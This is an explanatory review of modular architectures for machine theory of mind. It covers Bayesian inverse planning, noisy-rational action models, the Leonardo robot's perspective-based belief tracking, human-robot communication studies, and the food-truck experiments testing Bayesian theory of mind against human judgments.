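# Modular architectures for inferring human beliefs, desires and intentions for planning

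## The parts of a model of another person's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and use them to explain and predict what that agent does. Researchers have tried to give a version of this ability to robots and software that work alongside people. One way is to use a modular architecture, which has separate parts for what a person believes, what they want, what they intend right now, and how they turn all this into action.

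The term "theory of mind" comes from a study of chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

A machine that helps people needs both forward and inverse models of them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe forward models as predicting what a person will do from assumptions about their beliefs and goals, and inverse models as inferring those beliefs and goals from what the person does. They regard the inverse model as necessary for any system that is to assist or collaborate with people. In what follows, the actor is the person whose mind is modelled, the observer is the system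 that watches the actor and infers their mental states, and an assistant is an observer that also acts to help the actor.

### Belief, desire and intention

Psychologists use a story to test children's theory of mind. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is now in the box. *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'* (Leslie, Friedman and German, 2004) reports that typically developing children pass from about the age of four, while younger children usually fail.

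A belief is what the actor takes to be true of the world. Sally goes to the basket because of her belief, even though it is false. A desire is what the actor wants in general. Sally likes her marble and wants to have it. An intention is the particular goal the actor has settled on now, which for Sally is getting to the basket.

Neither belief nor desire predicts an action by itself. Leslie and his colleagues describe a variant of the standard test in which Sally has to put a piece of fish under one of two boxes, and does not want to put it under the one with a sick kitten. The kitten changes boxes while she is out. Sally again has a false belief about where something is, but this time she wants to avoid it, so she goes to the box where the kitten really is. Only about 35% of the four- and five-year-olds who passed the standard test predicted this.

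To compute with these notions, researchers give each a mathematical form. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write a belief as a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and a desire as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the actor wants it. An intention is often just a place. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulate pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations in six categories. A pedestrian's desire is a lasting set of preferences over the destinations, the belief is a list of 24 yes-or-no entries for whether each one is open, and the intention is the single destination the pedestrian has committed to on this trip. Every destination is in fact open,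 so each "closed" entry is a false belief. A pedestrian who wrongly believes that a favourite place is closed heads for another one, often of the same category. (Doering and colleagues use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably, and other papers write "intent".)

### From observation to action

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, give the forward chain in its barest form, as three functions applied in order. Let o be what the actor has just perceived, b the actor's belief, z the intention and a the action. Then

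b(new) = m(b, o)

z = g(b(new))

a = f(b(new), z)

The function m is the belief module: it takes the old belief and a new observation and returns an updated belief. The function g is the desire module, which predicts the intention from the belief. The function f is the actor's planner, which predicts an action from the belief and the intention. (Some papers call it the action model or forward model.)

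Seeing the marble go into the basket sets Sally's belief b to "marble in basket". Sally doesn't see Anne move the marble, so m receives no input and b doesn't change. The desire module turns this belief into the intention to reach the basket, and the planner turns the intention into steps across the room. The marble's true position affects the predicted actions only through what Sally perceives, so a model of this kind can predict that she will search in the wrong place.

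In these three lines, Oguntola and colleagues include desire in the function g rather than giving it its own symbol, so a person with different desires would need a different g. Doering and colleagues make desire a separate input, d, so the intention comes from g(b, d) plus some randomness. This makes it possible to change a person's desires in the model without changing g.

Many systems express the whole chain as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that must act without seeing everything that matters. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the observations the agent can receive, a rule for how likely each next state is after an action, and a rule for how likely each observation is in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state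 depends only on the present state and the action. To plan, the agent also needs rewards or penalties, which represent its desires. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief about it, updates that belief after every observation, and uses it to choose actions. Suppose Sally thinks there is a 90% chance that the marble is in the basket and a 10% chance that it is in the box, so she looks in the basket first. When she finds it empty, she becomes certain that the marble is in the box.

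If the agent can see the entire state, its beliefs match the facts and the description reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot has a cost of 1. Their own models are also of this kind, so they could not represent Sally's mistake because they have no separate belief.

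### Running the chain backwards

An observer sees a person's actions and has to infer the mental states behind them. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it, from which we conclude that they are hungry and looking for something to eat. But they might have been checking whether there was milk for tomorrow. From behaviour alone, the observer can only judge which explanation is more probable.

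Inverse planning is the method of inferring beliefs and goals by working out under which of them a planner would have produced the observed actions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains the name: planning takes a goal and gives a plan, and inverse planning takes a plan and gives a goal. The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a known belief b and an observed action a,

P(z | a, b) ∝ P(a | b, z) · P(z | b)

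The term on the left is the probability of intention z once the observer has seen the action. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with this belief and this intention would act in this way, and the actor's planner supplies it. The last term is the prior, the probability of the intention before the observer sees the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate intention, then scales the results to add up to 1. A component that takes a belief and an action and returns these probabilities is an inverse action module, whether it computes the formula each time or is a neural network trained to output the probabilities directly.

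The planner has to return probabilities for this to work. If it returned only the single best action, one clumsy step would rule out the actor's real goal for good. Most systems therefore assume that the actor is noisy-rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always choosing the best. The usual formula is

P(a | b, z) = exp(β · Q(a; b, z)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′; b, z))

where Q(a; b, z) is the value of taking action a and then carrying on as well as possible towards z, and the sum runs over every action a′ that the actor could take. The number β sets the noise. At β = 0 the actor picks at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. Signs differ between papers. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), Q is a negative cost, as here, while *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a positive cost and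 puts a minus sign before β. The probabilities come out the same.

A person stands in a corridor with an exit several steps away on either side. The person can step left or right, each step lowers a plan's value by 1, β is 1, and the observer starts by giving each exit a probability of 0.50. If the person wants the left exit, d steps away, going straight there lowers the value by d. Stepping right first lowers it by d + 2, because the person has to undo that step. The two values differ by 2 whatever the distance, so the probability of a step left is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, and the probability of a step right is 0.12. If the person wants the right exit, the two probabilities are swapped.

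Now the person steps left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are heading for the left exit is 0.88 × 0.50 / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50) = 0.88. This becomes the prior for the next step. If the person steps left again, the probability rises to 0.88 × 0.88 / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98. If they step right instead, the probability returns to 0.50, provided the model assumes that the goal stays fixed.

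How quickly the observer's inference shifts depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the first step raises the probability of the left exit to only 0.55, while at β = 2 it raises it to 0.98. The observer can also use the same quantities to predict the next move, by averaging the planner's predictions over both exits and weighting each by its current probability. After one step left, the chance of another is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

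People seem to reason in a similar way, at least in simple mazes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving towards one of three marked goals, and stopped each animation partway to ask which goal the dot was after. When a solid wall stood in the way, the route around it was about the shortest path to two of the goals, and participants rated those two about equally until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, the same detour led participants to rate one of the two goals as less likely much earlier, because a sensible planner heading there would have gone through the gap.

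The noisy-rational formula covers only some human failings. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of human rationality is false, and point to the many systematic violations that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. The exponential adds scatter around the best action but no bias. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (2021) argues that the formula accounts for low-level slips in action but not for mistaken goals or plans. If someone in the corridor has planned badly and walks briskly to an exit that does not lead to their car, the formula treats them as someone who wants that exit.

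That paper models slips in another way, by assuming a small fixed probability that the actor takes some other available action at random. In the corridor, an error rate of 0.12 would give the same numbers as above. The two assumptions give different predictions when some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrong step were ten units worse than the right one, the exponential formula with β = 1 would put its probability below one in 20,000, whereas the fixed error rate would leave it at 0.12.

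So far the observer has known what the actor believes. Suppose instead that the observer doesn't know this, and that the actor only wants to get outside but the nearer exit, on the left, is locked. A planner given the facts predicts a step right, while a planner given the belief that the left exit is unlocked predicts a step left. A step left is therefore evidence that the actor doesn't know about the lock. If the actor's desire is also unknown, the observer may have to infer belief and desire together, as the 2017 model of Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues does.

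### Two planners

An assistant contains two planners that are easy to confuse. The actor's planner is part of the model of the person and predicts what the person will do, given their beliefs and intentions. The assistant's planner chooses the assistant's actions, using the assistant's own view of the world and the probabilities it has inferred about the person. Oguntola and colleagues explicitly separate the two. Their action model can forecast the observed person's behaviour, but they do not build it to train an agent to perform the task.

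A robot watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away. Its model of Sally should predict that she will go to the basket, and its own planner should produce a plan to tell her about the box or fetch the marble from there. If the robot fed its own knowledge into the planner in its model of Sally, it would expect her to go straight to the box and would see no reason to help. If it used that planner to choose its own actions, it would go to the basket too.

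The planners also differ in what counts as a good action. Suppose an assistant in the corridor can open one of the doors in advance. Opening the correct door scores 1, opening the wrong one scores −10 (perhaps it sets off an alarm), and waiting scores 0. After the person's first step left, opening the left door has an expected score of 0.88 − 1.19, or about −0.31, so the assistant should wait. After the second step, the expected score is about 0.80, so the assistant should open the door. At both steps, the actor's planner computes how likely each movement was under each goal. The assistant's planner decides whether to wait, based on scores that the person in the corridor may know nothing about.

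### Two meanings of "modular"

In this engineering sense, a system is modular if its parts have named inputs and outputs and a designer can replace or edit them one at a time. In the forward chain, m must return a belief and g must return an intention. A designer can therefore write m by hand as a set of rules, train g as a neural network, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm for f. Oguntola and colleagues also give a reason not to train three networks end-to-end, that is, as one system from input to final output. Such training doesn't force the value that the second network passes to the third to be an intention, so it could be any code that helps predict the action.

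Named values also make it possible to predict what a person would do if one of those values were different, which can't be done with a model that only predicts behaviour. Doering and colleagues change one entry in a pedestrian's inferred belief from "open" to "closed", hold everything else fixed, and recompute the destination to predict what the pedestrian would do if they believed the place was shut.

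Psychologists also use the word "module", but to make a claim about the brain. Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, define a mental module by restrictions on the flow of information: other parts of the mind cannot access its internal steps, or it cannot use information from elsewhere in the mind. In the standard example, a visual illusion, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found them the same length. Such modules also tend to be fast and involuntary, and to handle only one kind of input. Scholl and Leslie argue that theory of mind has an innate modular basis. Their opponents hold that children develop it through general learning from evidence, much as scientists develop theories.

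Psychologists dispute whether theory of mind as a whole has a specialised mechanism behind it. The engineering designs do not depend on the answer, because they divide theory of mind into several parts. Engineers also split a system into modules largely to see and change its intermediate steps, whereas a mental module's intermediate steps are inaccessible to the rest of the mind.

A component called "belief" may, however, hold something that merely correlates with behaviour rather than a belief. Doering and colleagues point out that nobody can tell the difference without known beliefs and desires to compare against, so they use simulated pedestrians, whose beliefs the simulation's designers know. Three questions therefore apply to every system. What does each part compute, and from which inputs? Did the designers write it by hand or train it, and if they trained it, on what data? Did they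 test it against known mental states, against the judgments of human observers, or only by how well it predicted the actor's next move?

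## Robots that track by rule what a partner has seen

The simplest belief module applies the rule that people believe what they last saw. A robot that follows this rule needs no training data about human beliefs, but it has to work out what the person can see at each moment and record it. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) implements this rule in Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. Leonardo locates objects and people with ten motion-capture cameras, which track reflective markers on the objects and on each person's headband and gloves.

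### Filtering the robot's view

Leonardo first builds its own beliefs. Its software labels each observation with features such as colour, shape and position. It then groups observations that are close together and alike into objects, merges these with the objects it already remembers, and deletes outdated records. In one example, five observations of buttons and lights become three records: a red button that is on, a green one that is off and a blue one that is on. Each belief is a remembered description of an object, not a probability distribution over states of the world.

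To model a person, the robot runs a second copy of this belief system on filtered data:

O′ = { P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1 }

O is everything the robot currently senses. V(o) is 1 if the person can see observation o and 0 if not. P converts the robot's coordinates into the person's. To compute V, the robot projects a cone from the person's position in the direction they are facing. It excludes everything outside the cone or behind an obstacle it can detect.

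A single set of records, with each object tagged as visible to the person or not, would be unable to represent a false belief because it would still hold the object's true location, though it would be simpler to keep. Suppose a person sees cookies go into box A and chips into box B, and then leaves. Someone swaps the snacks and closes the boxes. The filter passes nothing to the model of the person during this time, so the model stays the same. When the person comes back and sees the boxes, the model records them as closed but still has the cookies in box A.

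### From a movement to a goal

Leonardo's knowledge of tasks consists of schemas handwritten by its designers. Each schema links the conditions for an action, the action and its expected result. For example, unlocking a box makes it possible to open it, and opening it makes it possible to take the cookies. When the robot plans its own actions, it works back from a goal through the schemas to find what it must do first. When it interprets a person, it works through them in the opposite direction, from the person's action to a goal.

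When the person reaches for the lock on box A, for example, the robot maps the arm movement onto its own body and finds the closest match among the movements it can make. It learns this mapping beforehand, from a short session in which a person imitates its poses. It then searches the person's modelled beliefs for an object near the hand that would suit the action. A reach near a lock fits the schema for unlocking. The lock belongs to the box whose fastening is within 20 cm of it, and the person believes that this box contains cookies, so the robot infers that they want cookies. It stops inferring further goals when there are no more schemas or when more than one next step is possible.

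To help, the robot searches its own beliefs for an object that matches the one the person wants, and finds the cookies in box B. It works down through the schemas again, this time using its own beliefs, and finds that it could either unlock box B or release a matching snack from a dispenser. It can choose between these options using a rule such as least effort.

The same schemas therefore serve as both the actor's planner and the assistant's, and only the beliefs differ. This saves the designers from writing a separate model of human behaviour, but it assumes that people go about a task as the robot would. The robot also keeps only one candidate goal, without a probability. Breazeal and her colleagues say that more complex settings would need several hypotheses, each with a probability.

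### Leonardo and 20 people on the same tasks

The researchers based a test of helping on the Sally-Anne story. An actor working with the experimenters tried to open a locked box, and either the robot, Leonardo, or a human participant could help. The 20 participants, from the MIT community, had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips within reach. They could use one of them but were not allowed to talk to the actor. Leonardo lacks the dexterity to hand things over, so it had a control panel that opened either of two small boxes near the actor, one holding cookies and the other chips. In a second condition, Leonardo had no panel and could only point.

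| Situation | Actor's belief | People who gave the right food (of 20) | People who gave the wrong food | Leonardo without its panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves the food | True | 16 | 2 | No action |
| Food swapped while the actor is out | False | 14 | 3 | Points to the right box |
| As above, but the actor first tries a third box, which holds a key | False | 13 | 0 | Points to the useful key |
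| Two actors; the one who missed the swap returns | False | 14 | 0 | Points to the right box |
| Two actors; the one who saw the swap returns | True | 13 | 4 | No action |

With the panel, Leonardo opened the correct small box in all five situations. Without the panel, the robot did nothing when the actor was already at the right box and needed no directions. Most of the participants who gave no food helped in another way, usually by pointing.

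The situation with the third box takes the most steps to work out. The actor believes the chips are in box B and knows the key to B is in box C, so they reach for C first. But the chips are now in box A, and the key to A is on the table. The robot has to use the actor's beliefs to infer from the reach for box C that the actor wants chips, and then use its own beliefs to find the key to A.

Breazeal and her colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot and were surprised by how many participants made mistakes. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the food was and who believed what, whereas the robot had markers on every object and a stored record for each actor. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Leonardo understands people better than people do. The robot's results are also a single outcome per situation, not a success rate over repeated trials.

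A second experiment tested the filter by switching it off. A teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks but left a blue block empty because a barrier hid it from the teacher's view. A simulated Leonardo learned the rule "fill all the holes" with the filter on and "fill all but blue" with it off. The researchers gave the same demonstrations to 41 people, either from a live teacher or as pictures on a screen. In every task and condition, the robot's preferred rule was also the most common one among the people, but it was not always a majority choice. In the peg task, only 6 of the 20 people who watched the live teacher chose a rule that took account of what the teacher could see, while 13 chose assorted other rules, some based on numbers or spatial patterns that Leonardo could not represent.

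### Speaking only when a gap matters

A robot that reported everything its partner had missed would soon become tiresome. Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami, at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, worked on this problem in 2016, and Devin (2017) made that work part of a larger system in *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*. Her robot and its partner follow a shared plan, a set of actions for one or the other to carry out, only some of them in a fixed order. The robot estimates what the partner knows about the goal, the progress of the plan and the state of the world, and compares this with its own knowledge.

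Suppose the robot salts the pasta water while its partner is out of the room. When the partner returns, they can see the pot but not the salt. If their next job is to season the water, they will probably salt it again, so the robot should tell them it has been salted. If their next job is to lay the table, they don't need to know, and the robot can keep quiet. Devin's design covers several such occasions, including when a person is about to act, when the robot can prevent a mistake, and when a person unexpectedly does nothing.

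Devin evaluated the complete system in simulation and in a user study with real robots, for which she put together a new questionnaire. Besides tracking beliefs, the system postpones some decisions, such as who will do which action, until the work is under way. People's opinions of the whole system therefore cannot show how much the belief tracking contributed.

Her robot deals with gaps in knowledge while the two are carrying out the plan, but Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) address them during planning. Their planner has rules for what each agent will be able to observe during the task, so it can predict where beliefs will diverge and decide in advance whether and when the robot should communicate. In the kitchen, such a planner could also have the robot wait to add the salt until its partner is there to see it.

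### Do people notice?

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find a robot easier to understand when it takes account of their beliefs. Their model represents where the person believes two toys are and which one they want the robot to fetch first. It updates probabilities for both by Bayes' rule and learns its actions by trial and error in simulation, so it is not a pure rule system. The robot's speech, however, follows a fixed script.

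The study ran online with 110 participants and a simulated robot. Participants saw where a ball and a teddy bear were in a room. Fog then covered the room and the toys changed places, so anyone who sent the robot for the ball sent it to the teddy bear. Each participant met one of four versions of the robot:

- The version using belief and desire reported that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other place.
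- The version using belief alone reported the swap and picked up the toy without asking.
- The version using desire alone went where the participant had sent it and announced that it was picking up the suggested object.
- The version using neither went to the other place and announced that it was picking up the object.

A transparency score combined participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and whether it behaved as they expected. Both versions that used beliefs scored significantly higher than the two that did not. Adding desire to belief made no significant difference to the score. Participants also rated the version that used both belief and desire as more competent than the two that ignored beliefs, but ratings of warmth and discomfort did not differ significantly.

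Participants trusted the version using belief alone significantly more than the version using neither. No other difference in trust was significant, so the results did not support the researchers' prediction that trust would rise with transparency.

The transparency result may simply reflect the fact that only the two versions that used beliefs told participants about the swap. A robot that announced every moved toy, without modelling anyone's mind, might have scored just as well. The evidence that the robot corrected false beliefs is also indirect, because the researchers asked participants how much it had helped them understand the changes but did not test what they believed afterwards.

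In *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 143 participants rated a robot as more transparent when it explained its actions. But they gave lower ratings when the explanations took account of what they already knew. Perhaps people like to hear the whole explanation even when they already know part of it. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) points out that even an accurate correction may fail if people find it intrusive or unreliable.

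### What rules give and where they break

The main advantage of rules is that designers can inspect the result. If Leonardo predicts that someone will open the wrong box, its designers can find the record that places the cookies in that box and trace it to the last time the person saw them. Given correct information about who saw what, the rule always produces the same belief, and the designers can change the rule without retraining anything.

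Leonardo can, however, infer only goals that are in its library. If someone reaches for the lock on box A to check that it is secure, Leonardo will match the reach to unlocking and infer that they want cookies. If the box holds two snacks, the robot cannot tell which one the person wants and infers only that they want to open the box.

Perception causes a different problem, because V is either 0 or 1. A person who is facing the table but reading a message on their phone is inside the cone, so the robot records that they saw the swap. If the robot judges correctly 95% of the time whether a person saw an event, and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges 20 events in a row correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A wrong record stays in the model until the person looks at the object again or the robot deletes it. Leonardo did not have to recognise the objects, because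 it relied on motion-capture markers, but a robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to recognise them with cameras.

Even a robot that perfectly tracked what people see could get their beliefs wrong, because people forget. Leonardo's belief system can delete old records, so a designer could add forgetting, but would have to decide when each person forgets each fact. People also infer things they did not see. Someone who comes back to find crumbs beside box B may guess that the cookies are now in that box. Leonardo's filter would count the crumbs among the things the person saw, but Leonardo has no rule for inferring from them that the cookies were moved, and its designers could not write a rule for every clue.

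A robot can cope by reconsidering its model of the person when they do something unexpected. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) have the robot simulate several hypothetical versions of its teammate, including ones with different knowledge and beliefs, to look for the most likely cause of the surprising action. If the person who missed the swap walks straight to box B, the robot can then consider that they learned of the swap in some way the robot did not observe.

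## Bayesian theory of mind and the food-truck experiments

Leonardo assigns a person one goal and takes the person's beliefs from a record of what they have seen. Bayesian theory of mind is a model that assigns a probability to each of many combinations of belief and desire, and uses every action as evidence about both. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) introduced the model, and Baker and colleagues developed and tested it further in 2017.

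Different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same action. In an example from the 2011 paper, Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box.

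### The campus scene

A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots for them. From his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The observer looks down on the campus and sees both spots.

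The model first computes what the student can see. He can see in every direction, except where buildings block his view. The 2011 version also includes a small probability that he fails to notice something in plain view.

The belief module then applies Bayes' rule:

b(new)(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) · b(y)

Here y is one possible arrangement of the trucks, x is the student's position and o is what he sees from there. Suppose he starts out 80% sure that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, with 10% each for the Lebanese truck and an empty spot. While the building blocks his view, what he sees is equally likely under all three arrangements, so his belief doesn't change. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two arrangements drop to zero (if he never misses anything). Unlike Leonardo's model of a person, this model can include beliefs about a place the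 student has never looked at.

The model represents the student's desires as a reward for eating at each truck. In the 2011 version, each reward takes one of seven values from −20 to 100, and every action subtracts 1. The model assumes desires stay the same throughout the walk, while beliefs may change.

The actor's planner is noisy-rational and uses the exponential formula from the first section. It uses the student's belief to weigh the effort of looking behind the building against the chance of finding something better there.

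Suppose the Korean truck is 4 steps from the office and worth 40 to the student, so going straight there has a value of 36. The far spot comes into view after 8 steps. From that point it is 4 more steps to the far truck or 10 steps back to the Korean one. If the Mexican truck is worth 80, and p is the probability the student gives to finding it, then looking has a value of

p · (80 − 4) + (1 − p) · (40 − 10) − 8 = 22 + 46p

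This is more than 36 when p is above about 0.30. If the Mexican truck is worth only 60, p has to be above about 0.54. A student who goes to look may therefore be keen on Mexican food and fairly hopeful of finding the truck, or less keen but more confident that it is there.

### The joint posterior

For a single observation followed by a single action, the observer's calculation is

P(b₀, b₁, o, d, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, d, s)

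The student starts with belief b₀, sees o in situation s, updates his belief to b₁ and takes action a because of his desires d. The first factor on the right comes from the actor's planner, the second from the belief module and the third from the line-of-sight rule, and the last is the prior.

The observer computes the probability of each belief at time t and each set of desires, given the student's path up to time T and the true positions of the trucks. T can be later than t, so the student's actions at the end of the walk can change the inference about what he believed at the start.

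The program computes this by testing a list of hypotheses, which it builds by placing possible starting beliefs and rewards on grids with seven levels. With three trucks, this gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 sets of rewards, and the program solves a planning problem for each. For each starting belief, it then follows the observed path, updates the belief with what the student would see at each point, and multiplies together the probabilities of the steps he took. The calculation resembles the forward-backward algorithm, a standard method for inferring a hidden sequence of states from evidence before and after each moment. Finally, the program averages over all the hypotheses to give an expected reward for each truck and an expected degree of belief in each arrangement.

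### A student who turns back

The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought he would find it on the other side of the building.

The campus distances above are enough to reproduce this inference on a small scale. Suppose the student's favourite truck is worth 80, his second choice 40 and his last choice 0, and β is 0.2. To simplify the arithmetic, the example reduces the walk to two choices: whether to pass the Korean truck, and whether to turn back on seeing the Lebanese one. The table compares four hypotheses that start out equally likely. In the first three, Korean is his second choice, and "expects" means a probability of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the other two possibilities.

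| Hypothesis | Chance he walks past the Korean truck | Chance he then turns back | Probability after he walks past | Probability after he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Mexican, expects to find it | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Wants Mexican, expects an empty spot | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Wants Lebanese, expects to find it | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.46 | Below 0.001 |
| Wants Korean | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

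When the student walks past the Korean truck, he probably wants something else, but the observer can't tell whether it is Mexican or Lebanese food. His turning back almost rules out Lebanese food, because a student who wanted it would have stayed to eat. The probability that he most wants Mexican food is now 0.95, although the Mexican truck isn't on campus.

The observer infers the student's earlier belief from the same calculation. A student who wanted Mexican food but expected an empty spot would probably have settled for Korean without going to look, so the detour suggests that he expected to find the Mexican truck. He held this false belief only at the start of the walk, because he then saw the Lebanese truck there instead.

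The model has no separate variable for the student's intention. Baker and colleagues note that it can produce and interpret his behaviour without the goals that seem natural to attribute to him, first to find out what was behind the building and then to go back for Korean food. It doesn't need these goals because looking is worthwhile whenever it might lead to a better lunch. If the wall had a window closer to the student than the corner is, the model would in some cases predict that he goes to the window first.

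### Comparing the model with people

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of walks like this one. Shading marked what the student couldn't see. They rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The 2017 analysis covers 73 scenes, which differ in the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and whether a truck is in the far spot. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The 2011 paper reports 0.90 and 0.76 for 54 scenes. The two results are probably not independent, since both papers describe 17 recruits from MIT, one man excluded because he misunderstood the instructions, and the same initial set of 78 scenes.

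The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Averaging within types raises the correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. But once Baker and colleagues controlled for scene type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no significant relation to people's judgments of desire. Those judgments hardly varied within a type, so the high correlation for desires mostly reflects the model's ability to distinguish the seven types. Judgments of belief did vary within types, and the model's predictions still had a modest partial correlation of 0.28 with them.

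Beliefs may be harder to judge than desires because people's movements are more direct evidence of what they want than of what they believe. When someone reaches for a glass, you can see that they want it, but you can't see as directly what they think is in it.

In the second experiment, an actor looked for lunch among three carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, in spots to the north, west and east. Participants weren't told which cart was where and had to work it out from his path alone. They knew that he liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that the Colombian cart was always open. There are six ways to arrange the carts and four combinations of open and closed, so the model considers 24 possible worlds.

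On one path, the actor looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and then returns to eat at the north. The north cart can't be Afghani, because if it were open he would have eaten there at once, and if it were closed he couldn't eat there now. If the Afghani cart were in the east, he would have kept looking for it, so it must be in the west and closed. He came back to the north without checking the east, so the north cart must be Burmese, which leaves Colombian in the east. The participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's inference.

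Across 19 scenes and 176 people recruited online, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with people's. The researchers had not designed the model for this task, in which the observer knew the actor's preferences and had to infer the state of the world. The model used the same parts as before.

### Removing one part at a time

A high correlation is possible even if some parts of the model are unnecessary, so Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions and with a formula based on movement alone. The table gives the correlations with human judgments.

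| Model | What changes | Desires, experiment 1 | Beliefs, experiment 1 | Cart locations, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | The actor knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | Steps cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | Weighted motion cues replace the whole chain | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief tests the belief module. It can't represent a false belief, so it can't reproduce people's judgments about what the student expected to find. It also does worse at inferring desires. A student who knew where the trucks were and ended up at the Korean one should have gone straight there, so TrueBelief can explain the detour only as noise. It doesn't infer the desire for Mexican food because that desire explains the detour only if the student had a false belief.

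NoCost tests one part of the planner by removing the penalty for walking. The student then loses nothing by looking behind the building, even when he expects to find little there. His detour therefore gives almost no evidence of his confidence, and the model can't reproduce people's judgments of his beliefs.

MotionHeuristic does not model beliefs, desires or planning. It adds up cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck, using weights that the researchers fitted to the participants' answers. There were 10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. In the first experiment, its predictions correlated with participants' belief judgments as well as the full model's did, so the full model's correlation on beliefs doesn't by itself show that people were reasoning about a mind. However, the heuristic's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each,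 and it was the worst of the four models on desires. In the second experiment it did much worse than the full model, even though participants were judging where carts stood and no question mentioned beliefs or desires.

The 2011 paper also tests a version of the model in which the student has an initial belief but never updates it. The correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.61 for desires and from 0.76 to 0.39 for beliefs. A student who can't learn from what he sees has no reason to turn back, so this version can only explain his turning back with very strange starting beliefs.

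### Whose mind the model predicts

The designers specified every part of the model by hand, including the line-of-sight rule, the belief update, the possible rewards, the penalty for each step and the planning method. They fitted only a few numbers, chiefly the noise β, to ratings from people who watched the animations rather than to data on how people search for food.

The student is a moving shape whose path the experimenters chose, so there are no real beliefs to check the inferences against. The correlations therefore measure agreement between the model and human observers. If the model and the participants made the same mistake about a real student, the correlation would be just as high.

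In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) claims that we expect others to be roughly rational and explain their actions by finding the beliefs and desires that make those actions look most sensible. The theory explicitly does not assume that people always plan rationally. The 2017 paper suggests that this expectation may be close to the truth for walking to food, since people probably plan such walks efficiently. In other situations, people may overestimate others' rationality, and an assistant using this model would then make the same error. Doering and colleagues can check inferred beliefs directly on their simulated pedestrians, and they use an informed Bayesian model as a baseline.

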